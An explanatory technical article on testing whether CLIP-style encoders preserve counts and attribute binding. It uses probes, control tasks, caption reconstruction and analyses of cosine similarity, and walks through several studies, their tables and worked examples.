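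Deng and colleagues also tested whether distances give correct answers. They wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number, and counted how often the correct answer lay closer to the question. The encoders averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those built from large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. These results show that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare quantities, but the numbers may still be in the embeddings, because placing "over 15%" nearer to "20%" than to "5%" requires an encoder to compare the numbers as well as preserve them. The encoders also did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, as they would if they tended to favour the larger number regardless of the question.

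### Training a probe to read the number

A linear probe predicts the number as w·z + b, where z is the embedding and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Yue and Vance trained one on the pooled CLIP vector that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium receives, using prompts of the form "a photo of twelve cribs" with 64 kinds of object and 23 number words. They left one number word out of the training data and checked whether the probe ranked it correctly against the other numbers for the same object. It did so in 98% of pairs for numbers from 2 to 8 and in 89% for numbers from 12 to 30, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

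The probe had never seen the missing word, so it could not have memorised the answer. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) used the same safeguard on an earlier generation of encoders, training its probes on 80% of the numbers and testing them on the rest. Passing this test is strong evidence that the vector represents size in a form a simple model could use. It does not show that the image generator uses that information, and this one stopped following number words soon after ten.

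Ranking numbers correctly is also easier than recovering them exactly, and a robot that has to bring three cups needs the exact number. Yue and Vance simulated a loose estimator, which multiplies the true number by a random factor. For numbers between 12 and 30, it ordered 71% to 79% of pairs correctly but gave the exact number only 5% to 7% of the time. Their CLIP probe ranked numbers better than this estimator, but they did not report how often the probe recovered the exact number, and they call it descriptive.

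Other work also finds that models represent the order of numbers but blur their exact values. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that language models keep the numbers from 1 to 9 in sequence across different tasks. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced number words through an image generator. The prompt "three apples" mainly activated an internal feature for "three", with weaker activity for "two" and "several", whereas "five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight. This blur may arise inside the generator, after encoding. An auditor who cares about exact counts should therefore train the probe on neighbouring numbers (two against three, three against four) and report each pair separately, because a probe that separates "two" from "eight" may still fail to separate "five" from "six".

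### Did the encoder keep the number, or did the probe learn it?

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from an embedding that still identifies the words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained a second probe of the same design to predict these labels. The labels have no pattern, so this probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

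They tried the method on ELMo, an early language model, with part-of-speech tagging as the real task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of real accuracy and more than 20 points of memorisation. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The control also changed how two ELMo layers compared. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), which suggests that the first layer did better because the probe could more easily identify each word from it.

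*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control differs in kind from the real task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has one label, so the best model for the control just memorises each word's label. As an alternative, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. Labels that a probe has to memorise take more bits, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

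Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that random labels for words suit properties of words, but that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. This problem matters more here because the count in a pooled embedding is a property of the whole sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that suggests a solution. It probes a language model's internal states at successive steps of its reasoning, where the step alone partly predicts the label. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same step. The shuffled labels are still related to the step, so only the real probe's advantage over the control counts as evidence.

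For counting, the auditor can shuffle the numbers among sentences that name the same object. If "eggs" usually comes with "twelve" in the data, it still will after shuffling, so a probe that has learned only this association will do equally well on the original and shuffled sets. Belinkov's review describes two further comparisons. One uses the same encoder with random weights, because even random networks pass on a good deal of information about their input. The other trains a model directly on the sentences to estimate the best achievable performance. If that model also fails, the test data are probably at fault.

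### How much information, and for which reader?

Probe accuracy depends on the family of rules that the probe may use. Xu and colleagues introduced a measure, usable information, that includes this family, V, in its definition. It equals H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z), how much the embedding Z lowers the best average log loss that rules in V can achieve when predicting the number Y.

Suppose half the instructions say "two" and half say "three", and the embedding is a single number z. Every "three" gives z = 0. Half of the "twos" give z = −1 and the other half give z = +1, depending on the wording. Let V contain all logistic rules, which turn wz + b into a probability. Such a rule can make "two" more likely as z rises or as z falls, but not both. The best rule therefore ignores z and gives each number a probability of 1/2, so both terms are 1 bit and the usable information is zero. If an extra layer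 first computes z², every "three" gives 0 and every "two" gives 1. The same family can now separate them with probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as we want, and the usable information is 1 bit. The encoder is the same in both cases, so in this example it keeps the number, but a linear reader cannot get the number from z.

Because H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest loss that any rule in V achieves, the loss of one trained probe can only be equal or higher. Apart from sampling error, the probe therefore gives a lower bound on the usable information. If it assigns probability 0.9 to its answer and is right 90% of the time, its average loss is

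0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so at least 0.53 of the 1 bit is available to readers of that kind. A probe that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of zero, which says nothing about whether a better-trained probe would succeed. Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates from data come close to the true value when the family is simple enough. For linear rules, the possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

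The auditor should choose V to resemble the reader. A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for a small one-layer policy network, and a larger probe for an image generator. Training both shows whether the extra flexibility matters. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared the two in large language models and found that probes with a hidden layer of 256 units had no clear advantage over linear ones.

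For linear rules with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information equals the variance of the number multiplied by R², the share of that variance that the regression explains. R² is easy to misread when embeddings are long and test sets are short. Deng and colleagues trained linear probes on 70% of their answer sentences, tested them on the rest, and reported the adjusted version,

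1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

where n is the number of sentences and p the length of the embedding. The adjustment assumes that n is larger than p + 1. With 300 test sentences and embeddings of 768 numbers, the denominator is −469, so any imperfect fit gives a score above 1, and worse fits give higher scores. Deng and colleagues treated higher as better. They concluded that numbers were easier to read from the older encoders than from those built on language models, and that probing is therefore an unreliable guide to performance.

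If n was 300, undoing the adjustment reverses the ranking. Ordinary R² is then about −0.55 to 0.80 for the five older encoders and about 0.67 to 0.87 for the six open encoders built on language models. On these figures, the language-model group does better, as it did on the question-answering test, and the probes recover numbers quite accurately from several encoders that scored barely above chance with cosine similarity. However, the data were split by sentence, so the same number could appear in both training and test data, and the probes may have partly memorised individual numbers.

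A linear classifier on embeddings of 768 numbers can generally fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 769 sentences. The test should therefore measure accuracy only on sentences outside the training set.

### Rebuilding the whole sentence

A probe tests for one property that the auditor has chosen. A decoder that has to reconstruct the whole sentence from its embedding tests for everything at once, so its mistakes can reveal losses that nobody thought to look for. Kamath and colleagues applied this test to CLIP and other text encoders in 2023. For each encoder, they trained a language model, T5-large, as the decoder on the text of about three million web captions. They then tested it on 18,100 invented captions that ranged from "a cat" to "an orange cat to the left of a dog". They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right.

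They compared two sizes of CLIP with two variants. NegCLIP had extra training on captions with rearranged words, and RoBERTa-CLIP's text encoder started out as a language model. SBERT learned from text alone to give similar sentences similar vectors. They tuned the last encoder, a T5 model, to make its captions recoverable. The table gives the percentage of captions reconstructed exactly. The first column of results is an average that excludes counts and negations, and each of the others covers captions of the type shown.

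| Encoder | Average | "a cat and a dog" | "two cats" | "two orange cats" | "two cats and four dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.5 | 48.4 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| NegCLIP | 28.6 | 52.8 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-CLIP | 28.9 | 47.6 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| SBERT | 41.6 | 56.0 | 37.3 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Tuned T5 | 92.9 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

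Captions with two counts were almost never recoverable. The encoders may lose numbers, but the decoder could also produce much the same pattern. Web captions seldom state counts, as Kamath and colleagues found in their later study of caption writers, and the decoder was also trained on captions from the web's alt-text. A decoder that has rarely seen two counts in one sentence is unlikely to write them, whatever the embedding contains. SBERT did fairly well on "two cats" but scored zero on "two cats and four dogs", which also suggests the decoder is responsible. The tuned T5 encoder could have settled the question by showing that the decoder can write such captions when the embedding contains the information, but the 92.9% figure excludes counts.

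Exact matching adds to the problem. Three of the encoders often turned "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which keeps the count but scores zero. Short captions also failed when words were added, as when "a tarantula" became "a tarantula in a hand". The smaller CLIP rebuilt 3.0% of captions like "a cat" and 38.2% of captions like "an orange cat", though the second type contains more information. It also rebuilt 0.3% of captions like "two cats" and 15.0% of captions like "two orange cats". Rebuilding "two orange cats" requires recovering or guessing "two", so the 0.3% greatly understates what the embedding holds.

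Comparisons between encoders are safer than absolute scores, because each decoder had the same training. The decoders rebuilt 37.3% of captions like "two cats" from SBERT's vectors and 3.0% from the larger CLIP's vectors, which are equally long. The gap was much smaller for single animals (54.0% against 33.0%). CLIP therefore probably represents counts less clearly than SBERT, even if the absolute scores are too low.

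### Is recovery necessary?

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether CLIP models also fail to match captions to pictures when the decoder can't rebuild the captions. They collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word, such as "before" and "after", and had each CLIP model match the captions to the photographs. For the larger CLIP, the results of the two tests mostly matched. The decoder had rebuilt 81.8% of adjective captions, and the model's image score on adjectives was 65%. For captions that place one object to the left or right of another, both figures were about 4%. When the decoder failed on at least one caption of a pair, the image score was zero 96% of the time and the text score was zero 83% of the time. When it rebuilt both captions correctly, the image score was still zero 59% of the time and the text score 47% of the time. Kamath and colleagues conclude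 that a model can't match captions well unless they can be recovered from its encoding, but that this alone is not sufficient.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is strong. The decoder rebuilt 92.3% of RoBERTa-CLIP's captions of the type "a cat on the left", but the model's image score on matching photographs was 1%. The text embedding contained the object's position, so the failure lay in the image encoder or in the comparison of the text and image embeddings.

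The claim that exact reconstruction is necessary for matching is harder to defend. The models passed only 4% (image score) and 17% (text score) of the pairs with a failed reconstruction, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so these exceptions do not count against the claim. But those pairs may have come largely from the spatial and temporal groups, which could be difficult for the image encoder as well, so the correlation does not show that the text encoder caused the failures. RoBERTa-CLIP is also a counterexample, because the decoder rebuilt only 17% of its adjective captions, yet the model had an image score of 80% on adjectives. Exact reconstruction is therefore evidently not necessary. Matching does require the embedding to contain the property in some form, but a failed decoder, like a failed probe, cannot prove that the property is absent.

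The inference has even less support for counting, because the 600 pairs of photographs include no counting items. Yue and Vance also provide evidence against it. Using a probe on a pooled CLIP vector, they recovered the order of number words almost perfectly for small numbers. Their vector comes from an image generator's CLIP encoders, so they did not test the same model, but their result makes it unlikely that CLIP's text embeddings lose number completely.

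A fairer reconstruction test for counts would train the decoder on sentences in which all the numbers are common, and score only whether it recovers the number. The auditor could also give the decoder the embedding of "two cats" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "two cats" and "three cats". To correct for the decoder's general preference for one phrase over the other, the auditor can average the same comparison over embeddings of unrelated sentences and subtract the result.

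### Counting what is in the picture

Even if the instruction encoder preserves "three cups", the robot still has to detect how many cups it has put down, and the image encoder can lose that count. The same tests apply with small changes. Shrinking the camera image can remove information, as cutting a sentence short does. If two distant screws merge into one blob, no later component can count them. For images, a minimal pair is a scene with and without one object, and a paraphrase is the same number of objects in a new arrangement. Three cups usually cover more of the picture than two, so as a control for the probe, the auditor should vary the size of the objects so that the covered area does not reveal the number.

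Tests of CLIP's matching score suggest that CLIP keeps a rough count, since OpenCLIP models counted well above chance in the study of caption writers. The score also depends on the text encoder and cosine similarity, so it does not measure how much the image encoder alone retains.

Far stronger models still miscount. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right four times in a row in only 85.8% of families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting alone for 23%. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near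 misses. Another language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. Some model had already failed each question, so the error rates do not carry over to ordinary use.

Reasoning effort made little difference to Gemini 4 Carbon's results in vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut it from high to low, the share of families the model solved reliably fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. A lossy image encoder would produce this pattern, because reasoning cannot restore information that the embedding lacks. A language model that misreads a good embedding would produce it too. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need access to the image vectors, which the makers of commercial models rarely give. With an open model, the auditor can train a probe to predict the count from the vectors of pictures that the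 model miscounts. If the probe is also right on miscounted pictures outside its training set, the encoder has kept the number and the language model has failed to use it.

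## Testing whether a similarity score can read the distinction, with attribute binding as the example

After a probe finds a distinction in an embedding, the auditor still has to check whether the method the system uses to read the embedding can detect it. For CLIP, that method is often just the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a caption and a picture. This score is poor at capturing attribute binding, the matching of properties to objects. For a picture of a red square and a blue triangle, CLIP scores "a blue square and a red triangle" about as high as the correct caption.

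There are two possible causes. The encoders may reduce each input to an unordered list (red, blue, square, triangle), in which case they need retraining. Or the embeddings may record which color goes with which shape, but in a form that cosine similarity cannot compare, in which case a new scoring rule may be enough.

### Probes against the cosine score

Koishigarina and colleagues separated the two causes using computer-generated scenes of two objects. CLEVR contains simple coloured shapes, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE contain animals with different textures. They first used CLIP's cosine score to choose between the correct caption and one with the two attributes swapped. They then trained linear probes on the frozen image embeddings and, separately, on the text embeddings. Each probe predicted an attribute of one kind of object, such as the colour of the cube. The table gives accuracy in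 per cent.

| Scenes | Cosine score (guessing: 50) | Probe on images | Probe on text | Guessing, for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56 | 96 | 100 | 12.5 |
| PUG:SPAR | 51 | 99 | 99 | 25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 12.5 |

The probes recovered almost every pairing from embeddings on which the cosine score was little better than chance. As the number of objects grew, probe accuracy stayed above 80% on text but fell gradually from about 90% to about 60% on images. In another test, half the pictures had a single red sphere hidden among green spheres and red cubes. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the picture's contents would hardly change. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's caption score stayed at chance.

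These results are compatible with the reconstruction test, in which a decoder often failed to rebuild captions from CLIP's text embeddings, because the probe's task is easier. The decoder trained on web captions and had to get every word right. The probe picks one of four or eight attributes, and it trains on sentences of the same form as the test sentences. Its success shows that a simple probe can recover the pairing when there are few attributes and the sentences follow a regular form.

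The test scenes were also less novel than they may sound. Koishigarina and colleagues kept each "binding pair" in a single part of the data. A probe can hardly learn to answer "red" for cubes without seeing a red cube, so presumably only the combination of two coloured objects was new in the test scenes. Whether a reader can handle a coloured object it has never seen is a harder question.

### A control that kept some of the pairings

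A linear probe on hundreds of numbers can succeed in many ways, so Koishigarina and colleagues built a control. They trained encoders from random weights to report which attributes were present, with no reward for linking attributes to objects. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The researchers conclude that such encoders lack the structure needed for binding.

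The figure for text is too high to support that conclusion. If an embedding contained only "red, blue, cube, sphere", a probe asked for the cube's colour could only guess between red and blue. It would be right half the time, or slightly more often if both objects can have the same colour. The probe's 85% accuracy means the control encoder must have preserved many of the pairings, although nothing in its training rewarded this. Even untrained networks preserve some pairings. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, probed encoders with random weights and identified whole objects with 60% accuracy from text and 71% from images.

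A probe score near 100% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the lead over the control is the better measure. CLIP beat the control by about 30 points on images and 15 on text, so its training seems to make pairings easier to read.

### Repairing the score with one matrix

If both embeddings contain the pairings, a better comparison should detect them. In LABCLIP, Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the usual score v·t with v·At, where v is the image embedding, t the text embedding and A a square matrix. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the score unchanged. Training then adjusts it to lower the scores of captions with swapped attributes, while both encoders stay frozen.

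On test scenes, accuracy in choosing between correct and swapped captions rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The matrix can only recombine numbers already in the text embedding, so the text encoder must have kept the pairings of attributes with objects.

The probes' weights suggest why the original score fails. A probe's weights point in the direction along which an embedding records, for example, that the cube is red. The cosine similarity between the text and image probes' weights was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets. Both encoders recorded the pairing, but in nearly unrelated directions, so the dot product barely reflected whether the text and image agreed on it. After the repair, the cosine similarities were 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65.

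The gains on photographs were smaller. The next table gives percentages for CLIP and two repairs, LABCLIP and NegCLIP. NegCLIP's extra training changed all of CLIP's weights. Both repairs were trained on COCO captions and shuffled versions of them.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 82 | 81 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62 | 74 | 75 |
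| COCO, correct match ranked first | 30 | 41 | 41 |

The attribute test is the closest to binding, and it improved by only six points. Part of the larger gains may not depend on the images. CLIP's image embeddings share a large common component m, so the score includes a term, m·At, that depends only on the caption. Training against shuffled captions can therefore produce a matrix that gives odd sentences low scores, a known shortcut in ARO and SugarCrepe. This shortcut cannot explain the results on the artificial scenes, where the swapped caption is as plausible as the correct one. LABCLIP was also slightly worse than CLIP at naming single objects, so an auditor who adopts such a matrix should retest basic tasks like this one.

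Cosine similarity can also fail between two images, so poor alignment between text and images is not the only problem. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether 26 vision encoders could match a query picture to another with the same shapes in the same positions. The two pictures used different colours so that colour could not help. The eight encoders trained to match images with text, including CLIP and SigLIP, scored between 9.0% and 13.8%, and only one other encoder scored that low. The best encoder, Barlow Twins, which learned from images alone, scored 44.6%. Common measures of how evenly an encoder spreads its embeddings did not predict these scores (correlations of about 0.1). The task links shapes to positions rather than colours to shapes, so the results do not contradict the colour probes, but they do mean that a system that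 compares pictures needs its own binding test.

### Red squares and blue triangles in four coordinates

A small example shows how a dot product can fail or succeed at binding. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, with one coordinate each for red, blue, square and triangle. A red square is then (1,0,1,0) and a blue triangle is (0,1,0,1). If the embedding of a scene is the sum of its objects, then

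red square + blue triangle = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1),

blue square + red triangle = (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).

The two scenes collide, and no reader can tell them apart.

If each colour-shape pair has its own coordinate, in the order red square, red triangle, blue square, blue triangle, then a scene with a red square and a blue triangle becomes (1,0,0,1), and a scene with a red triangle and a blue square becomes (0,1,1,0). We can then use dot products to answer both general and specific queries.

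| Query | Vector | Red square, blue triangle | Blue square, red triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| "red square" | (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| "red triangle" | (0,1,0,0) | 0 | 1 |

A scene with no red in it, such as a blue square and a blue triangle, is (0,0,1,1) and scores 0 for "red".

Pair coordinates require a larger vector, because the number of values for each property is multiplied rather than added. Eight colours and three shapes need 11 separate coordinates or 24 pair coordinates. Three properties with 50 values each need 150 separate coordinates, or 125,000 if every combination has its own. Pair coordinates also weaken general queries, because the vector for "red" must be spread across every kind of red object. With all vectors scaled to length one, the cosine between "red" and a two-object scene with one red object is 0.5 if there are two shapes, but only 0.1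 if there are 50.

Both drawbacks can be reduced. An embedding can keep the separate coordinates for general queries and add a second part for the pairs. The second part does not need a coordinate for every pair, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. One way to get such directions is to represent "red" and "square" by random lists of +1 and −1 and multiply the lists entry by entry. In 512 dimensions, the product for "red square" typically has a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, with the product for any other pair. This method also gives "red square" a vector even if the training data contains no red squares.

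### How CLIP combines colour and shape

Uselis and colleagues asked which of these arrangements CLIP resembles. In their framework, binding requires both concept recognition, where every colour or shape in the scene must score higher than every absent one, and object recognition, where the same must hold for whole objects such as "red square".

They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it, then tried to rebuild each two-object scene as a sum of two such vectors. The sums explained up to 92% of the variation in CLIP's text embeddings and 84% in its image embeddings of PUG:SPARE scenes. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added another's, the result matched the intended new scene in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Linear probes work because each object contributes its own term to the sum.

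The object vectors are themselves mostly sums of concepts, as in the arrangement that collided. Adding up colours and shapes alone explained 84% of the variation for text and 71% for images, and the pairings are in the small remainder. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept part from each embedding, new probes recognised single concepts with only 6% accuracy for text and 5% for images, but they still identified objects with 99% and 85% accuracy.

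This remainder does not seem to follow a simple rule. The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted embeddings generally encoded the right concepts, with accuracy above 80% once training covered more than 30% of the objects. But they encoded the right objects less than 20% of the time for image encoders, and only slightly more often for the text encoder. CLIP seems to have a separate, more or less arbitrary vector for "red square" rather than computing one from "red" and "square".

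Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why the cosine score fails. If the text and image encoders have each memorised their own vectors for pairs, nothing makes the two agree on a new pair. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Complexity here means difficulty for the chosen networks, though two other prediction methods gave a similar pattern. Failing to find a simple rule also does not show that there is none. If the explanation is right, LABCLIP should do worse on colour-shape pairs left out of its training. Koishigarina and colleagues say their matching tests were not meant to measure this kind of generalisation. An auditor should therefore leave every red cube out of the repair's training data and test on red cubes.

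To find out whether any model of this type can bind, Uselis and colleagues trained their own. Each model had two encoders of about 20 million parameters, one for scenes and one for queries, and compared their 512-number embeddings by cosine similarity. In the main experiments, the scenes were lists of symbols rather than pictures. No object in the test scenes had appeared in training, and the wrong answers swapped properties between the scene's two objects. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to do well. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, object recognition went from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

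In the models that generalised, a formula that multiplies concept vectors, as in the random-list example, predicted the embeddings well, while one that only adds them failed at object recognition. Across about 500 models, those that fitted the product formula better tended to generalise better. When applied to CLIP, the product formula recovered concepts but almost no objects.

These experiments show that cosine similarity in 512 dimensions is compatible with binding, but not that more web data would produce binding in CLIP. The models here were trained on queries about whole objects, so training directly rewarded learning which properties belong together. Training on web captions seldom does this.

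### Does the geometry rule binding out?

Kang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by proof. They argue that no CLIP-type embedding space can represent basic content and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. If they are right, training a better encoder will not remove these limits as long as scores come from cosine similarity.

In their notation, i(x) is the embedding of a picture of x and t(x) that of the word, both of length one. Basic recognition requires, among other things, that a picture of x and y match the word for x better than the word for an absent object z:

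i(x, y)·t(x) > i(x, y)·t(z).

It also requires two pictures of the same object with different attributes to be more alike than pictures of different objects. For binding, a picture of x with attribute a must match "a" better than a picture of x with attribute b does, and scenes with swapped attributes must not coincide:

i(xₐ, y_b)·i(x_b, yₐ) < 1.

The proof has two steps. Lemma 1 places the picture of x and y where it is as close as possible to the pictures of x and of y and as far as possible from all others, by maximising

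i(x, y)·i(x) + i(x, y)·i(y) − Σ_z i(x, y)·i(z).

If the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero, the maximum lies in the direction i(x) + i(y). Lemma 2 then treats an attribute as a small addition to the object, i(xₐ) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a), where δ is small and p keeps the length at one. For two objects that are equally compatible with both attributes, the scene points in the direction

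(1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b),

where q plays the same part for b as p does for a. Nothing in this sum records which attribute belongs to which object, so the swapped scene has the same embedding. It is the (1,1,1,1) collision again.

Basic recognition only requires the present object to score higher than the absent one. A whole region of the space satisfies these inequalities, so they do not imply the collision on their own. The collision follows from Lemma 1's choice of the one point in that region that maximises a particular sum.

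A counterexample needs only one more coordinate. We start from the arrangement in which the two scenes collide, and suppose that their captions collide too. We set the new coordinate to ε for the first scene and its caption, −ε for the swapped scene and its caption, and 0 for everything else. We then multiply the old coordinates of those four vectors by √(1 − ε²) to keep their length at one. Both sides of the recognition inequality for either scene shrink by the same factor, so the inequality still holds. The conditions on single objects are unaffected. But the dot product of the two scenes drops from 1 to 1 − 2ε², so they no longer collide, and the cosine score can now choose the correct caption by a margin of 2ε². With ε = 0.1, the scenes have a cosine of 0.98 and the margin is 0.02. Multiplied by CLIP's maximum scale factor of 100, this margin gives odds of about 7.4 to one in favour of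 the correct caption.

When Kang and colleagues added random noise to their embeddings in simulations, the embeddings of the swapped scenes stayed almost identical. But random noise is unlikely to separate the two scenes the way a component chosen for that purpose can.

The spatial proof has the same gap. It uses three pictures. The first has its objects in the same locations as the second and in the same relation as the third. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be what remains of each embedding after removing the part that all three share. The spatial conditions require e₁·e₂ and e₁·e₃ to be positive. The proof again chooses each vector by maximisation, which makes e₃ the exact opposite of e₂, so the two products cannot both be positive. Without that step, both can be positive. For example, e₁ = (1,1)/√2, e₂ = (1,0) and e₃ = (0,1) make each product about 0.71.

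For negation, maximisation makes the vector for "not chair" the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then only as similar as "chair" and "penguin", even though many pictures fit both negated phrases. Adding a coordinate shared by all negated phrases fixes this. If each negated phrase is −0.8 times the original vector plus 0.6 in the new coordinate, two words with similarity s have negations with similarity 0.64s + 0.36, which is higher than s unless the words are identical.

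Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, gave an earlier impossibility proof with an even stricter requirement. It requires a true description to have a cosine of exactly 1 with the picture and a false one exactly −1, which forces every true description onto a single line. Brody says the proof leaves open what happens if a cosine close to 1 is enough.

A narrower version of Kang and colleagues' claim holds. If every embedding is a sum of concept vectors, scenes that differ only in which object has which attribute get the same embedding, and CLIP's embeddings are largely such sums. But the models that Uselis and colleagues trained met both recognition criteria on new objects almost perfectly, using only cosine similarity. LABCLIP's results also contradict, at least for attribute binding, the further claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot fix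 them.

### Keeping every word and every patch

Kang and colleagues' repair does not depend on their proof. They keep one vector for each text token and each image patch, instead of one for the whole caption and one for the whole picture. They then compute the cosine of every token with every patch, which gives a 30 by 197 grid they call a dense cosine similarity map. A small convolutional network turns the grid into a single score. They train this network on about 20,000 examples and leave CLIP frozen.

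The table compares ordinary CLIP with the version trained on COCO photographs, in per cent.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind, colours and shapes | 25 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Natural Colors, two-object version | 50 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| What'sUp, spatial relations | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| COCO, positions | 50 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| NegBench on COCO, negation | 25 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

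The improvement is large for spatial relations but uneven for binding. On ARO's attribute questions, the dense maps gain about as much as LABCLIP's single matrix did, though that result used a different size of CLIP. On CLEVR-bind, the dense maps still fail more than half the time.

Part of the gain comes from bypassing the text encoder. When a caption contains a listed word such as "left" or "not", the software replaces that word's row of the grid with a fixed random pattern. The network therefore learns what "left" means from a label that never went through CLIP, so the method partly adds a second route for information about the caption, as well as making better use of CLIP's output. Without these patterns, a version trained on artificial scenes fell from 62.6% to 48.6% on What'sUp. The method also requires someone to put each such word on the list.

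Kang and colleagues trained another small network on CLIP's pooled vectors, and it stayed at chance on What'sUp (25.4%). They take this to support their view that pooled vectors cannot be fixed. But a small transformer that they trained on the full grid, in place of the convolutional network, scored only 29.4%, although the grid evidently contained the answer. A network's failure after brief training is therefore no better evidence than a failed probe that the information is missing.

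Dense maps also have drawbacks. Accuracy at naming flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%, and on a set of everyday objects from 82.6% to 79.2%. Searching a large collection takes much more storage and computation, because the system has to store 197 vectors per picture and run the network on every caption-picture pair.

### How many dimensions does binding need?

Even if cosine similarity can bind in principle, CLIP's embeddings might have too few dimensions to hold all the pairs. Research on document search offers a way to check. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) consider n documents and ask for embeddings in which, for every set of k documents, some query ranks those k above the rest. Object recognition is the same problem, with the scene as the query and the possible objects as the documents. For a scene with a red square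 and a blue triangle, those two objects must score higher than all the others.

Suppose that every object in the scene must score at least 2γ higher than every absent one. Take two scenes, S and T, with an object that only S contains and another that only T contains. S must score the first object higher by 2γ, and T must score the second higher by 2γ. This is possible only if the two scene vectors are at least 2γ apart. Each scene can therefore have a ball of radius γ around it that does not overlap with any other, and all the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the number of scenes is at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d. Since there are C(n, k) ways to choose k objects from n,

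d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

The largest world in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues has n = 125,000 and k = 2, which gives about 7.8 billion possible scenes. With a required gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), the bound is 22.8/2.4 ≈ 9.5, so the encoder needs at least ten dimensions. Scenes with 20 objects would need at least 81. Real encoders may need far more than these minimums, but the bound gives no reason to think that 512 dimensions are too few.

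Weller and colleagues nevertheless attribute failures in practice to embedding dimension. Their test set, LIMIT, has 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model's top two results included less than 60% of the correct ones. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and the queries together.

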